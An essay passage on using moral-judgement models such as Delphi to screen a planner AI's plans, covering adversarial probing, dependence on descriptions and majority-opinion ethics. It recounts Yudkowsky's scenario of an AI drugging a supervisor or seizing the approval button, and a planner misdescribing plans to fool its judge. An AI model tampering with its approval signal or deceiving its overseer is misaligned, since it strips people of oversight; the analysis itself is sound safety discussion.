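Real errors aren't independent. A judge that reliably recognises theft will reject it however the planner words the plan, while one that has never encountered some kind of fraud may pass it every time. Average accuracy on ordinary cases is therefore a poor guide to how well a judge will screen a planner's output, and its makers need to know which kinds of bad plan it fails to reject.

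Visitors to Delphi's public website ran a search like this by hand. According to the Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, they found it fairly easy to get racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers. Delphi also labelled spending $15 billion on one's children's Christmas presents wasteful but spending $15 million okay. Jiang and colleagues took 78,131 of the visitors' queries, paid people to correct the answers, and used them to train an improved version. It rejected 0.7 per cent of the human rights statements, down from 1.3 per cent. Attacks can therefore improve a judge, provided that the attackers are website visitors amusing themselves and nothing depends on the judge's answers in the meantime.

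A judge also depends on the description it is given. When told that someone spoke loudly in a library because they had lied to people about a fire, Delphi called it rude, but it could hardly have taken the lie into account if the description had left it out. Barnett's proposal has the same weakness whenever the system seeking approval also writes the description.

In response to Barnett, Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody can connect a function to an AI "directly", because the function has to exist somewhere as a physical thing. If the function is a person pressing a button, the AI may discover that drugging the person, or building a robot to seize the button, also produces approval. Barnett answered that he expects supervisors will nearly always stay in control, since checking work tends to be easier than doing it and people can get help from tools that have no goals of their own.

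It is reasonable to expect a system that can tell right from wrong to keep another system's behavior ethical when people can check the other system's work. That expectation is much less secure when the other system produces plans faster than anyone can read them, or plans whose harm appears only years later. A good judge makes the problem smaller because developers no longer have to write a moral code by hand. But they still have to keep the judge honest and prevent the other system from manipulating it, and a judge's skill at answering moral dilemmas doesn't ensure either.

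### Is agreeing with most people enough?

A system that judges right from wrong might have learned the wrong thing even if nobody could fool it. *A Lesson From AI* (Wright, 2022) summarises an argument by Gonzalo Génova and colleagues that ethics can't consist in copying what most people do. Their example is the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people around the world chose whom a self-driving car should hit. Programming cars to follow the results would risk a tyranny of the majority, and the answers may reflect local custom more than how a car ought to behave.

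An anthropologist can learn to predict which acts a community condemns while thinking that the community is often wrong. Predicting verdicts is a useful skill, but it doesn't require her to have any moral views. Delphi doesn't need moral views to predict verdicts either. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that it describes the judgements of particular people, doesn't prescribe a moral truth, and isn't ready to guide anyone's daily decisions.

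How much this matters depends on the job. A hospital that wants its robot to be at least as polite and safe as a decent porter could rely on majority opinion for most situations in a corridor, except where the majority is prejudiced.

Jiang and colleagues took their method from a 1951 proposal by the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that patterns in many people's judgements could reveal the principles behind them. Rawls later added that principles of justice must sometimes overrule those judgements, so ethics has to reason from principles to judgements as well as from judgements to principles. To do both, the researchers built a second version of Delphi that combines its learned verdicts with rules such as "do not kill" and looks for the answer that best resolves the conflicts between them. It did 3.7 per cent better on morally charged questions designed to make it fail, and 2 per cent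 worse at matching the crowd's judgements. We can't tell from the crowd's labels how much of that 2 per cent came from mistakes in the rules and how much from mistakes by the crowd.
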